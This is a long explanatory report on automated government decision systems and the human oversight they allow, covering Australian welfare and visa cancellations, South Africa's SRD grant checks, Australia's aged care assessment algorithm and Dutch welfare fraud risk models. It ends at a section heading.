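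The second report also criticised Services Australia's letters for not explaining its penalty decisions well enough, and the software for automatically suspending payments in the Penalty Zone, which made it harder for people to contest a penalty. The Ombudsman proposed giving people five days to respond before a suspension. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

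Some cancellations have since returned. The Antipoverty Centre, a welfare campaign group, reported in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that DEWR would bring back paused powers on 26 October 2026. The group says the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in the year before the pause. The rules must reach well beyond the power that affected 964 people in more than two years. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the group objected that benefits could again end without human oversight and wrote that the responsible minister would not say she was confident the system was lawful.

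### Mr D's bridging visa

A month after its first report on automation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which examines a single complaint. It concerns a man the report calls Mr D, who was living in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa, which Australia grants to refugees, and held a bridging visa that kept his stay lawful in the meantime.

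The Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa, and Mr D went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal sent his case to one division and his family's to another, and declined his request to hear them together. The first division set aside the refusal and sent his application back to Home Affairs for a new decision. Three months later the second division did the same for his wife. It said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the other division had already decided his case.

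Home Affairs recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction, but left out the reason. The migration regulations end a bridging visa if the holder did not apply for review in accordance with the law, and a tribunal that receives an invalid application also says it has no jurisdiction. The software could not tell from the entry whether Mr D's application was invalid, and it cancelled the visa in October 2023. Mr D had made a lawful application and won.

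Officials then had several opportunities to find the mistake:

| Point in the case | What officials did | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the second ruling | Entered "no jurisdiction" without the reason | The tribunal's explanation and its ruling three months earlier |
| Cancellation | Left it to the software | Whether Mr D still had an open protection application |
| His lawyer sent the ruling and asked for a new bridging visa | Told Mr D to apply again | The document they had just received |
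| First new application | Rejected it as invalid, on the ground that he had no open application for a protection visa | The ruling that had sent that application back to them |
| Second new application | Rejected it as invalid because the cancellation still stood | Whether the cancellation was lawful |
| Complaints from Mr D | Replied that a decision, once made, "cannot be reviewed", and told him to stop making fresh complaints | His statement that the tribunal had returned his case |

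The first rejection was wrong in fact and law. The Ombudsman called the second factually correct but unreasonable, since the cancellation still stood, but only because Home Affairs had not revoked it. Officials had used the computer's output as a reason not to examine it. The reply to his complaints was wrong for the same reason. The department already had all the information it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful, and should have revoked it.

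Mr D's employer had suspended him because he no longer had a visa, and both he and his wife told the department that the family had no income. This lasted more than two months, until Home Affairs accepted his third application. It then wrote that his visa status "has been corrected. We trust that this resolves the matter." It didn't apologise or tell him about the government scheme that compensates people for defective administration. When the Ombudsman asked about compensation, the department replied that Mr D hadn't applied and that its website had information on the scheme.

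Home Affairs agreed to all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations. It would apologise for the cancellation and the two rejections, tell Mr D how to claim compensation, and deal with any claim quickly. It would also review how it records tribunal rulings, why the correction took so long, and whether its automated decisions have enough safeguards. One complaint can't show how often this happens, and someone without a lawyer or the persistence to apply three times might never have reached the Ombudsman.

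### South Africa's bank and database checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves, and now pays R370 a month. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes it as the country's first large-scale social grant to be fully digital. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs it and uses software to recheck eligibility every month.

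One check searches government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, for signs that the applicant has another source of money. The other queries the applicant's bank for how much came into the account that month. Anything above R624 leads to refusal, whatever the money was for. If the two results conflict, the bank result prevails.

Suppose an applicant named Lindiwe has no job, and the only money she receives in March is R700 from her sister to buy school shoes for a nephew. The bank check counts the R700 as income, and SASSA refuses her grant for the month. SASSA might refuse another applicant because the unemployment insurance database still lists a job that ended a year ago.

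Both could appeal to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but only online. Regulation 6(c) also provided that an appellant "may not submit any evidence or information" that SASSA did not already have from the application. The application form accepted only answers to its own questions and allowed no uploads. Lindiwe therefore could not send the tribunal her sister's message or the receipt for the shoes, and it would reconsider the same R700 deposit without them.

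The monthly cycle makes a wrong refusal harder to undo. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* explained in November 2026 that applicants must file a separate appeal for every month that SASSA rejects, and the tribunal takes 60 to 90 days to answer. A person with an outdated entry in a database could receive two or three more refusals before the first appeal is decided.

Jason Brickhill, counsel for the organisations that challenged the system, said that applicants lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, which he called "a massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The rate alone doesn't show that the tribunal was wrong, because people who don't qualify can appeal too. But a tribunal that consults the same records and can't receive new evidence will usually repeat the first result, even if it was wrong.

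Brickhill also said that database errors may wrongly exclude up to 33% of applicants. The research unit SALDRU and a Treasury team reached a similar figure in an October 2021 report. Because the unemployment data were one to two years old and people often move in and out of work, they estimated that the checks falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants. They did not count actual files, and their estimate predates the current regulations, but both sides in the litigation accepted that the databases were unreliable.

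### The High Court ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. In January 2025, Judge Twala (2025) ruled for them on almost every point in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

He struck out the provisions that authorised the bank and database checks. He wrote that it was "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date. He called the bank check a "blunt instrument", as SASSA's own reports had, because it ignored why money had arrived and whether relatives shared the account. He defined income as money that someone regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular payments that the person has a legal right to receive. Under those definitions, the R700 would not count against Lindiwe.

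On appeals, Twala deleted the word "not" from "may not submit", so that appellants could bring new evidence. The government's lawyers had already conceded that the procedure was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing. Twala warned that even a better appeal would come too late for people who need the grant to buy food. He also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices as well as online.

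Beyond the checks, the order declared the R370 grant and the R624 threshold too low and required a plan to raise them. It also required a plan for late payments, because 10% to 15% of approved applicants were not receiving their money each month. The government had asked for about two years to fix the problems, and the judge allowed four months for the plans. But he upheld the form's questions about how applicants support themselves, since SASSA can ask about a gift without treating it as income.

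### The government's case and the appeal

The National Treasury argued that any reasonable system checks who is entitled to public money, and that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, waste and payments to the wrong people. It said that no other method proves income as reliably as the bank check, and that without it the state would in effect be paying everyone. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary, but found that these served to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The Treasury denied that this was their purpose.

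The Treasury put the cost of excluding gifts and loans from income at up to R60 billion a year, compared with a total grant budget of R33.6 billion for 2024–25. On appeal, it put the cost of all the relief at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, or R93 billion to R109 billion, according to Roberts. These totals depend on how much the grant and the threshold rise, so they are not estimates of the cost of letting appellants send in a receipt. The Treasury also argues that the judge wrongly expected the state to budget for about 18 million people instead of the present 8 to 10 million, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*.

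The staffing objection bears more directly on human review. Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the social development department, told the appeal judges that about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". At ten minutes each, a million appeals a month would occupy about a thousand full-time officials. That is a considerable burden, but better data would prevent some appeals, and officials could read the evidence in disputed applications without handling every application by hand. Brickhill told the court that the order for in-person applications would add an option for a minority of new applicants and leave the online system running. He argued that if the government wants fewer recipients, it should change the eligibility criteria openly.

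Van Eeden also said that SASSA tells unsuccessful applicants why it refused them, and that they can correct the relevant database and appeal. That could help someone whose old job still appears in the records, but it would not help Lindiwe, because her bank record is accurate and the dispute is about how to interpret the deposit.

In March 2025, Twala allowed the government to appeal against the whole judgment, including the part on evidence, which its lawyers had conceded. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at SASSA offices. The government pointed to self-service kiosks, but Brickhill said these were a pilot and existed only at some offices. The Global Center on AI Governance, which took part as a friend of the court, argued that people who depend on a grant to survive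 must receive individual reasons they can understand.

The judges had still not ruled in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is holding back its plan for a permanent basic income until the court decides.

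## Australia's aged care assessment: assessors barred from changing the result

In Australian aged care, a trained assessor visits or telephones the applicant and records their circumstances in detail. Software then produces a result from this information, and since November 2025 the assessor has had no power to change that result.

The assessment result determines what an older person receives from Support at Home, a federal program that helps pay for services such as cleaning, meals and gardening. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

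### From the interview to a funding level

Assessors work for organisations that hold five-year government contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's (ANAO) page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. They enter their findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) distinguishes clinical assessors, who can complete comprehensive assessments, from non-clinical assessors, who can complete home support assessments. Both can type answers into the department's portal, use an app and upload the answers later, or fill in a paper copy first.

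Suppose that Joan, an invented 84-year-old, lives alone, has fallen twice and has begun to forget her medication. Her case goes through four steps:

1. The assessor records how well Joan manages everyday tasks, her physical health and frailty, her memory and her social circumstances.
2. A classification algorithm applies business rules to those answers and assigns her one of eight funding levels. Suppose it chooses level 1, worth $10,731 a year. Level 8 is worth $78,106.
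3. A second algorithm assigns her a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money.
4. The assessor prepares a support plan and can approve some services, within the limits that the software has set.

After an hour in Joan's kitchen, the assessor may conclude that level 1 is too low. The next level would give her at least $5,300 more a year, an increase of about 50%, but the assessor can't select it.

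The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* explains that the rules for the second step are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. The department told the same outlet that it was not aware of anyone using AI to conduct these assessments. Whether they use AI matters little to Joan, because a written rule can bind an assessor as firmly as a trained model can.

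On 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch, the department published information about the classification algorithm. In principle, outsiders could use it to check whether Joan's answers lead to level 1. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman welcomed the publication but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce real results. Until someone does, Joan's family can't confirm that her answers justify her level.

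Reproducing a result also would not show whether the rules are good. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record what care they needed, and then check whether the services they received led to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts read assessment answers and scored how much support they thought each person would need, and experts can disagree about that.

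The questionnaire also combines 11 tools. Researchers have validated each of them, but each has its own error rate, and the errors compound. If, hypothetically, every tool were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. Many small errors would not change a person's level, but someone close to a boundary could lose thousands of dollars a year because of one wrong score. An experienced assessor would be well placed to notice that error.

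### Why the law leaves no room for an override

Joan's funding level is an automated decision, even though a person interviewed her. The Ombudsman found that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, so some press coverage is wrong to call the tool's output a recommendation. The restriction covers eligibility as well as funding and priority, according to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile*, a French article on the Ombudsman's report. Assessment delegates, who exercise formal decision-making powers, cannot substitute another result either. The Ombudsman wants Parliament to give them that power.

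Public officials can use only the powers that legislation gives them, so a manager could not help Joan by rewriting the assessors' instructions. The aged care legislation gives assessors no discretion to change the result, so adding an override option to their software would have no legal effect unless the legislation were amended. In the job seekers' scheme, by contrast, Parliament had granted a discretion and the software left it out.

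The assessor would pass Baum and Laux's test, because the algorithms can't run without the answers the assessor collects, but the assessor can't change the result. At a Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked department officials what assessors were for if they couldn't override the tool and it took no account of their qualitative input. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the hearing was told assessors were there to run the algorithm.

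### How the override disappeared

Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who now receives home care herself, served on the working group that helped design the questionnaire. HelloCare (2026) reports that the group intended the tool to incorporate assessors' notes and adjustments, and that Henderson regards the final version as a betrayal of that intention.

The Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024. Assessors did not learn of this until much later. Guidance from May 2025 still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025). On 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, officials exchanged an email headed "Dot points on override" and marked as highly important, which appears in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated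 Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law. A public petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that other released emails show the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, about the lack of an override three days before the launch.

Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed. They could have pointed out which kinds of patient a fixed set of rules was likely to misjudge. The timing suggests that cost played a part, since public spending rises when an assessor raises a funding level, but the government's publicly stated reason is consistency.

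### The case for a fixed result

In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care". Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that Rae defended the tool as consistent and stressed that it relies on what assessors enter. The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and equitably.

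The algorithm gives everyone with the same answers the same funding level. If assessors could choose the level, two people with the same needs might receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor, and people who argued their case well might get more than people who didn't. With more than 100,000 people waiting, extra money for one person could also mean a longer wait for another.

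However, assessors still supply the answers and may record the same person differently, so a fixed rule removes only part of the variation. The rule can also be consistently wrong. If it gives too little weight to a rare disease, everyone with that disease gets too little funding, and no assessor can make an exception. Hindustan Times warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, particularly for people with cognitive, safety or complex care needs.

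The tool repeatedly failed, for example, to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move within months. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, called the announcement a confession. The government had at least admitted that the general rules didn't work for one group, but it did not create a pathway for people with other illnesses that progress quickly.

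The MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, which also complicates the argument from scarcity. Rae blamed the underspend on providers' limited capacity. If he is right, a shortage of services explains part of the waiting list, and refusing one person a higher level would not necessarily have meant more money for another.

As evidence that the tool was well tested, the department cites 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to adjust the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a UA.News summary of the Guardian's coverage, adds that government statements gave the impression that this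 work had covered the current model, although there had been no meaningful consultation on that model.

The department's figures are large, but they don't cover everything critics are asking about. A trial of the questions can show whether assessors understand them and whether older people can answer them, but not whether a particular set of answers should lead to level 3 or level 5. Liao reports evidence from the Senate that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. That is compatible with the department's figures, because the department had tried out the questionnaire and used past assessments to adjust the rules, but had not run the final rules under the new law and checked the results before the rollout.

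### Requests for internal review

Applicants who disagree with their level can ask the department to review it. It received 170 such requests in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year, under the old assessment system. Between the launch in November 2025 and early June 2026, a period of about seven months, it received 989. Liao gives these outcomes for the 606 requests that the department had finalised by then:

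| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department affirmed the decision | 92 |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

Reviewers changed the result in 132 (59%) of the 224 requests where they either affirmed or changed it. People with obvious errors have more reason to ask for a review, so this rate can't be taken as the tool's overall error rate. The figures also don't separate mistakes in the recorded answers from results that were wrong even though every answer was right. That distinction matters because correcting an answer doesn't change the rules.

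The 215 withdrawals are harder to interpret, because some applicants may have obtained a new assessment and others may have given up. Hindustan Times describes the process as cumbersome and stressful, and says that people often don't know the reasoning behind their score. Without that reasoning, an applicant who objects that the money is too little can't point to the answer that produced the wrong level. Requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network (OPAN) for information and advocacy rose by 50% over three months of the new system.

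Even 989 review requests are few compared with the 200,000 or more assessments that the department completed in 2024–25. But frail people who have finally been offered some help may prefer to take it rather than ask for a review, so the low number of requests is weak evidence that most people received the right level of help.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

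Anderson's report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He concluded that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The officials responsible for job seekers' penalties had also misjudged how their legislation and software fitted together. The consequences were wider in aged care because the restriction applied to everyone the tool assessed.

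He also found that public information did not adequately explain how answers became results, and said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The department had not complied with the Robodebt royal commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. Anderson wrote that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent, though consistency is the main benefit the department claims for removing the override.

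Other findings were that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work required, had not ensured that the contracted organisations met their quality control obligations, and had made too little use of complaints to detect faults in the system. These failures weaken Rae's defence that the tool relies on assessors' input. If an unqualified assessor overlooks a symptom, the algorithm will process the incomplete answer correctly and produce the wrong level.

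One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. She had considerable needs, but the system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months. If someone's condition is getting worse, the priority category can matter as much as the funding level, because by the time the money arrives she may need more help than it will buy. HeadTopics reports that more than 6,400 older Australians died while waiting for Support at Home funding. That figure doesn't show that the wait caused any of the deaths or that the algorithm ranked those people wrongly.

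The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that Anderson said many outcomes were inappropriate, but he based this on complaints and other concerns put to him, not on a measured error rate. His criticism of the missing override does not depend on that rate, because any set of rules will produce wrong results for some people, and the law allowed nobody at the assessment to correct them. But without a clinical evaluation, no one can say how often an override would be needed.

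Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was that Parliament should let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for an independent clinical evaluation, a comprehensive review of the assessment legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits.

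The department "noted" the recommendation on substitution without committing to adopt it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and promised to consider the report carefully.

### Editing the answers and escalating the case

The government had already made several concessions by the time Anderson reported. In June 2026 the department began changing how assessors could correct a completed assessment. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who said the new function created inefficiencies and avoided the deeper questions about the tool.

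Editing the answers would help Joan if the assessor had entered one fall instead of two, but not if every answer was accurate and the level was still too low. The assessor would then have to leave her with too little money or record something untrue to get her more. False answers would also spoil the data the department needs to find out where its rules go wrong. An override avoids this problem because it keeps the accurate answers on file beside the assessor's different conclusion.

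In July the government announced a further concession, under which assessors can refer complex cases to the department when the funding doesn't seem to match the person's needs. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) said in its headline that the concession had failed to quell anger. Liao explains that assessors could change what went into the system, but the algorithm still determined the funding. OPAN's chief executive, Craig Gear, called the move sensible but wanted independent advocates to take part and the government to clarify how people could appeal. Anderson doubted that the procedure was enough.

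On 16 October, ten days before Anderson's report, the government announced a new form of review for certain decisions in exceptional circumstances. It expects the review to be available in January 2027. The provider association Ageing Australia has also welcomed planned legislation to support human intervention when a funding level or priority is "clearly incorrect".

Much will depend on how officials interpret "exceptional" and "clearly". If Joan's assessor thinks she belongs one level higher, the result may be wrong by more than $5,000 a year without looking exceptional to an official who has never met her. A route for rare cases also does little to correct a rule that slightly underestimates the needs of thousands of people. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, which could detect that kind of error. The government plans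 to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027, more than a year after the tool came into use.

### The override bill and the Senate inquiry

Ruston's Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 would go further and let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output when, in their clinical judgment, it is wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm got their case wrong would have a right to reassessment.

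The right to reassessment matters because a new override alone would not help people who have already been assigned a level. The petition's organiser describes a partner with a brain tumour who had been on level 3 of the old four-level system. After reassessment, the algorithm put the partner on level 3 of the new eight-level system, with much less money, and the couple expect to give up the physiotherapy that keeps the partner walking. This is one family's account, but The Medical Republic also reports that the tool has rated people as needing less support than they were already receiving.

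According to the petition, the Senate has passed a bill to put people back in charge, but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee has since called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. This was one of 19 recommendations in the November 2026 interim report of its *Support at Home Program* inquiry. The inquiry began in November 2025 with terms of reference that covered access, fees and pricing but did not mention the algorithms, which became a central issue in the interim report. Cedar News reported the recommendation on 26 November in *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

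The proposals differ in who could intervene and how much that person could change:

| Proposal | Who could intervene | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Government's escalation pathway | Assessor, by referring a complex case to the department | The answers, with the algorithm still setting the level |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegate | A decision that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |
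| Ruston's bill | Qualified assessor | An output that clinical judgment shows to be wrong |
| Senate committee's recommendation | Clinician, at the point of assessment | The result of either algorithm |

The main practical difference between the committee's proposal and the government's is timing. The committee's override would let the assessor correct Joan's level before she received it, while under the government's later review the first result would stand until somebody noticed the mistake and asked the department to look again. The committee's version would also rely more on assessors' judgment, so the Ombudsman's finding about unchecked qualifications would matter more. The government could partly address its concern about consistency by requiring written reasons for every override and auditing assessors who changed results unusually often. Those records would also show which rules clinicians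 most often rejected, which the department cannot learn while overrides are barred.

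## Dutch welfare fraud scores: the childcare benefits model and Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Dutch tax authority used software to calculate risk scores for childcare benefit applications, and staff checked the highest-scoring files. Unlike Australia's aged care assessors, who knew the person they were assessing but could not change the result, the Dutch caseworkers could decide a case either way. However, the software did not show them why it had selected a case. The model became part of a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Amsterdam tried to build a fair and explainable model for welfare applications, called Smart Check, but stopped it after a pilot in 2023.

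### How the tax authority picked files to check

The Netherlands reimburses between 33.3% and 96% of a family's childcare costs, depending on income, and about 583,000 households receive the money. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a parent who received too much ends up with a debt. In 2013 the authority's benefits division began using a model to find applications that were probably wrong. The division's director said the purpose was to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments.

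The Dutch data protection regulator investigated the model, and its July 2020 report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, sets out how it worked:

1. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and regularly added new ones.
2. Training produced a scorecard, which assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare.
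3. Each month the software applied the scorecard to every application and gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to caseworkers. The tax authority also said that caseworkers in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other minus 1. The director said that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the risk but could not produce a high score by itself. Foreign parents can claim if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The tax authority said it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013, though surviving records document its use only from March 2016. The authority dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that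 citizenship no longer helped predict errors.

Caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score. Partly for this reason, *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), a study of the model's effects on human rights, calls the model a black box. But the tax authority had a readable version, since it gave the regulator eight scorecards that listed the indicators and their points. It could have told a caseworker, for example, that a file scored highly partly because the nursery was 40 kilometres from the family's home. The caseworker could then have asked whether a parent worked near the nursery. Instead, caseworkers had to search the whole application for a fault that might not exist.

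### Why the manual check did not protect families

When a claim was selected, the tax authority could withhold payment before anyone had looked at the file and ask the parent for documents. It paid the arrears only once a caseworker had approved all or part of the claim. When parents asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong, officials consistently refused to tell them, according to Amnesty International.

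A careful check could also do a family more damage than a careless one. Suppose a mother on a low income has childcare bills of €12,500 a year. The state advances her €12,000 and she must pay the other €500, but she pays only €450. A thorough caseworker will find the missing €50. The tax authority treated an incomplete contribution, or a missing signature on the childcare contract, as enough to reclaim the whole advance, so she would owe €12,000.

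The caseworker could also label her a fraudster, however small the error. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let her repay in instalments. It had adopted the €3,000 threshold purely to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. It also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its detection methods, which gave it a reason to pursue large claims whether or not they were justified.

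The model made some families more likely than others to go through this process, and the citizenship indicator shifted that risk towards foreigners. The process itself did not depend on the model, so Sanne would have owed the same €12,000 if an official had picked her file at random. The recovery rules harmed poorer families most because they had received the largest advances.

A rough calculation suggests that the algorithm played a smaller part in the scandal than the leading role it has in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an overview by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. If caseworkers checked only the top 100 files each month, they would have checked about 7,200 in six years. By mid-2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received compensation. Caseworkers may have checked more than 100 files a month, since the tax authority also mentioned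 the 0.8 threshold, but parents came under suspicion in other ways too.

### The group fraud investigations

One of those ways was a tip about organised fraud. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find "facilitators", often childcare businesses that it suspected of helping parents to make false claims. After a tip, staff pulled the records of every parent connected with the business, including their nationalities. They sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores, but the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use the model to choose these cases.

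In January 2014 the tax authority learned of 120 to 150 people whose tax returns contained false deductions for gifts. Someone had filed the returns from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, and officials suspected that this person was taking advantage of the taxpayers. In response, benefits staff retrieved the records of all 6,047 childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Amnesty International describes this as an investigation of all 6,047. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection regulator, says only that staff searched the records and found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority said it had not investigated the group further, but the regulator could not confirm this.

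A month later, two citizen numbers from an earlier fraud case became active again, and staff retrieved the records of all 363 Bulgarian applicants. They classed 246 as risky and decided to send them letters. Officials themselves had singled out both groups by nationality, so a fairer model would not have prevented this.

### What the investigations found

In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits division admitted that the authority's earlier statements were incorrect or incomplete. The regulator then visited the offices, took statements and demanded the scorecards. An employee had deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing data protection rules, so nobody could establish how often staff had run such searches.

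Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator also judged the last two violations discriminatory. It held the finance minister responsible for all three, and the state secretary for finance accepted its conclusions, according to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021). Nextens, a tax publication, reported a fine of €2.75 million.

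Amnesty International concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling and that the tax authority had not assessed its effects on human rights before using it. A foreign parent could get a higher score than a Dutch parent whose application was otherwise identical, which contradicts the government's reply that recording whether someone was Dutch did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty described the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

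A parliamentary committee of inquiry looked at the whole system, including the legislation. Its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), described parents who for years had no chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned the following month. It admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated, and it promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

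### What Amsterdam built instead

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later investigated the project with the city's cooperation. Their joint article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), explains that a caseworker reviewed every welfare application and referred suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. The investigators found no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations.

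Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in more of them. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The developers trained an "explainable boosting machine" on about 3,400 past investigations. This kind of model calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic of an application, adds them up and converts the total into a score. For an applicant with four addresses on file and substantial savings, for example, the model might add a little for the addresses and a lot for the savings, and a caseworker could see both amounts. A score above 0.56 meant that an application deserved investigation.

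The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies, characteristics that indirectly reveal others, as a postal code can reveal ethnicity.

According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, the software showed which data had led to each label. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second officer investigated it, and an income support employee made the decision, so a flag alone did not reduce anyone's benefit. Income support staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city trained employees to use the output and wrote instructions to counter automation bias. It also completed several impact assessments and drew on an auditing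 framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit.

These arrangements corrected several faults of the childcare model, but they applied after Smart Check had flagged an applicant. Daan's caseworker could see that his savings had raised the score, but not whether Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often than men. Finding that out required comparing the results for many applicants.

### The people Smart Check would have scored

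The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. Its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not approve it. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and members remained unpersuaded after two more meetings. In response to their criticism, the city reduced the number of characteristics and removed age.

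In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, so the 3% covers only part of what the city was looking for. Still, when fraud is this rare, a search for it can affect many innocent people. If 30 out of 1,000 applications are fraudulent and the city investigates 70, at least 40 of the people investigated have not committed fraud.

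The council could advise on the project but had no power to stop it. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. She said the councillors were "being informed" and had no vote on the system.

### Four ways to measure a wrong flag

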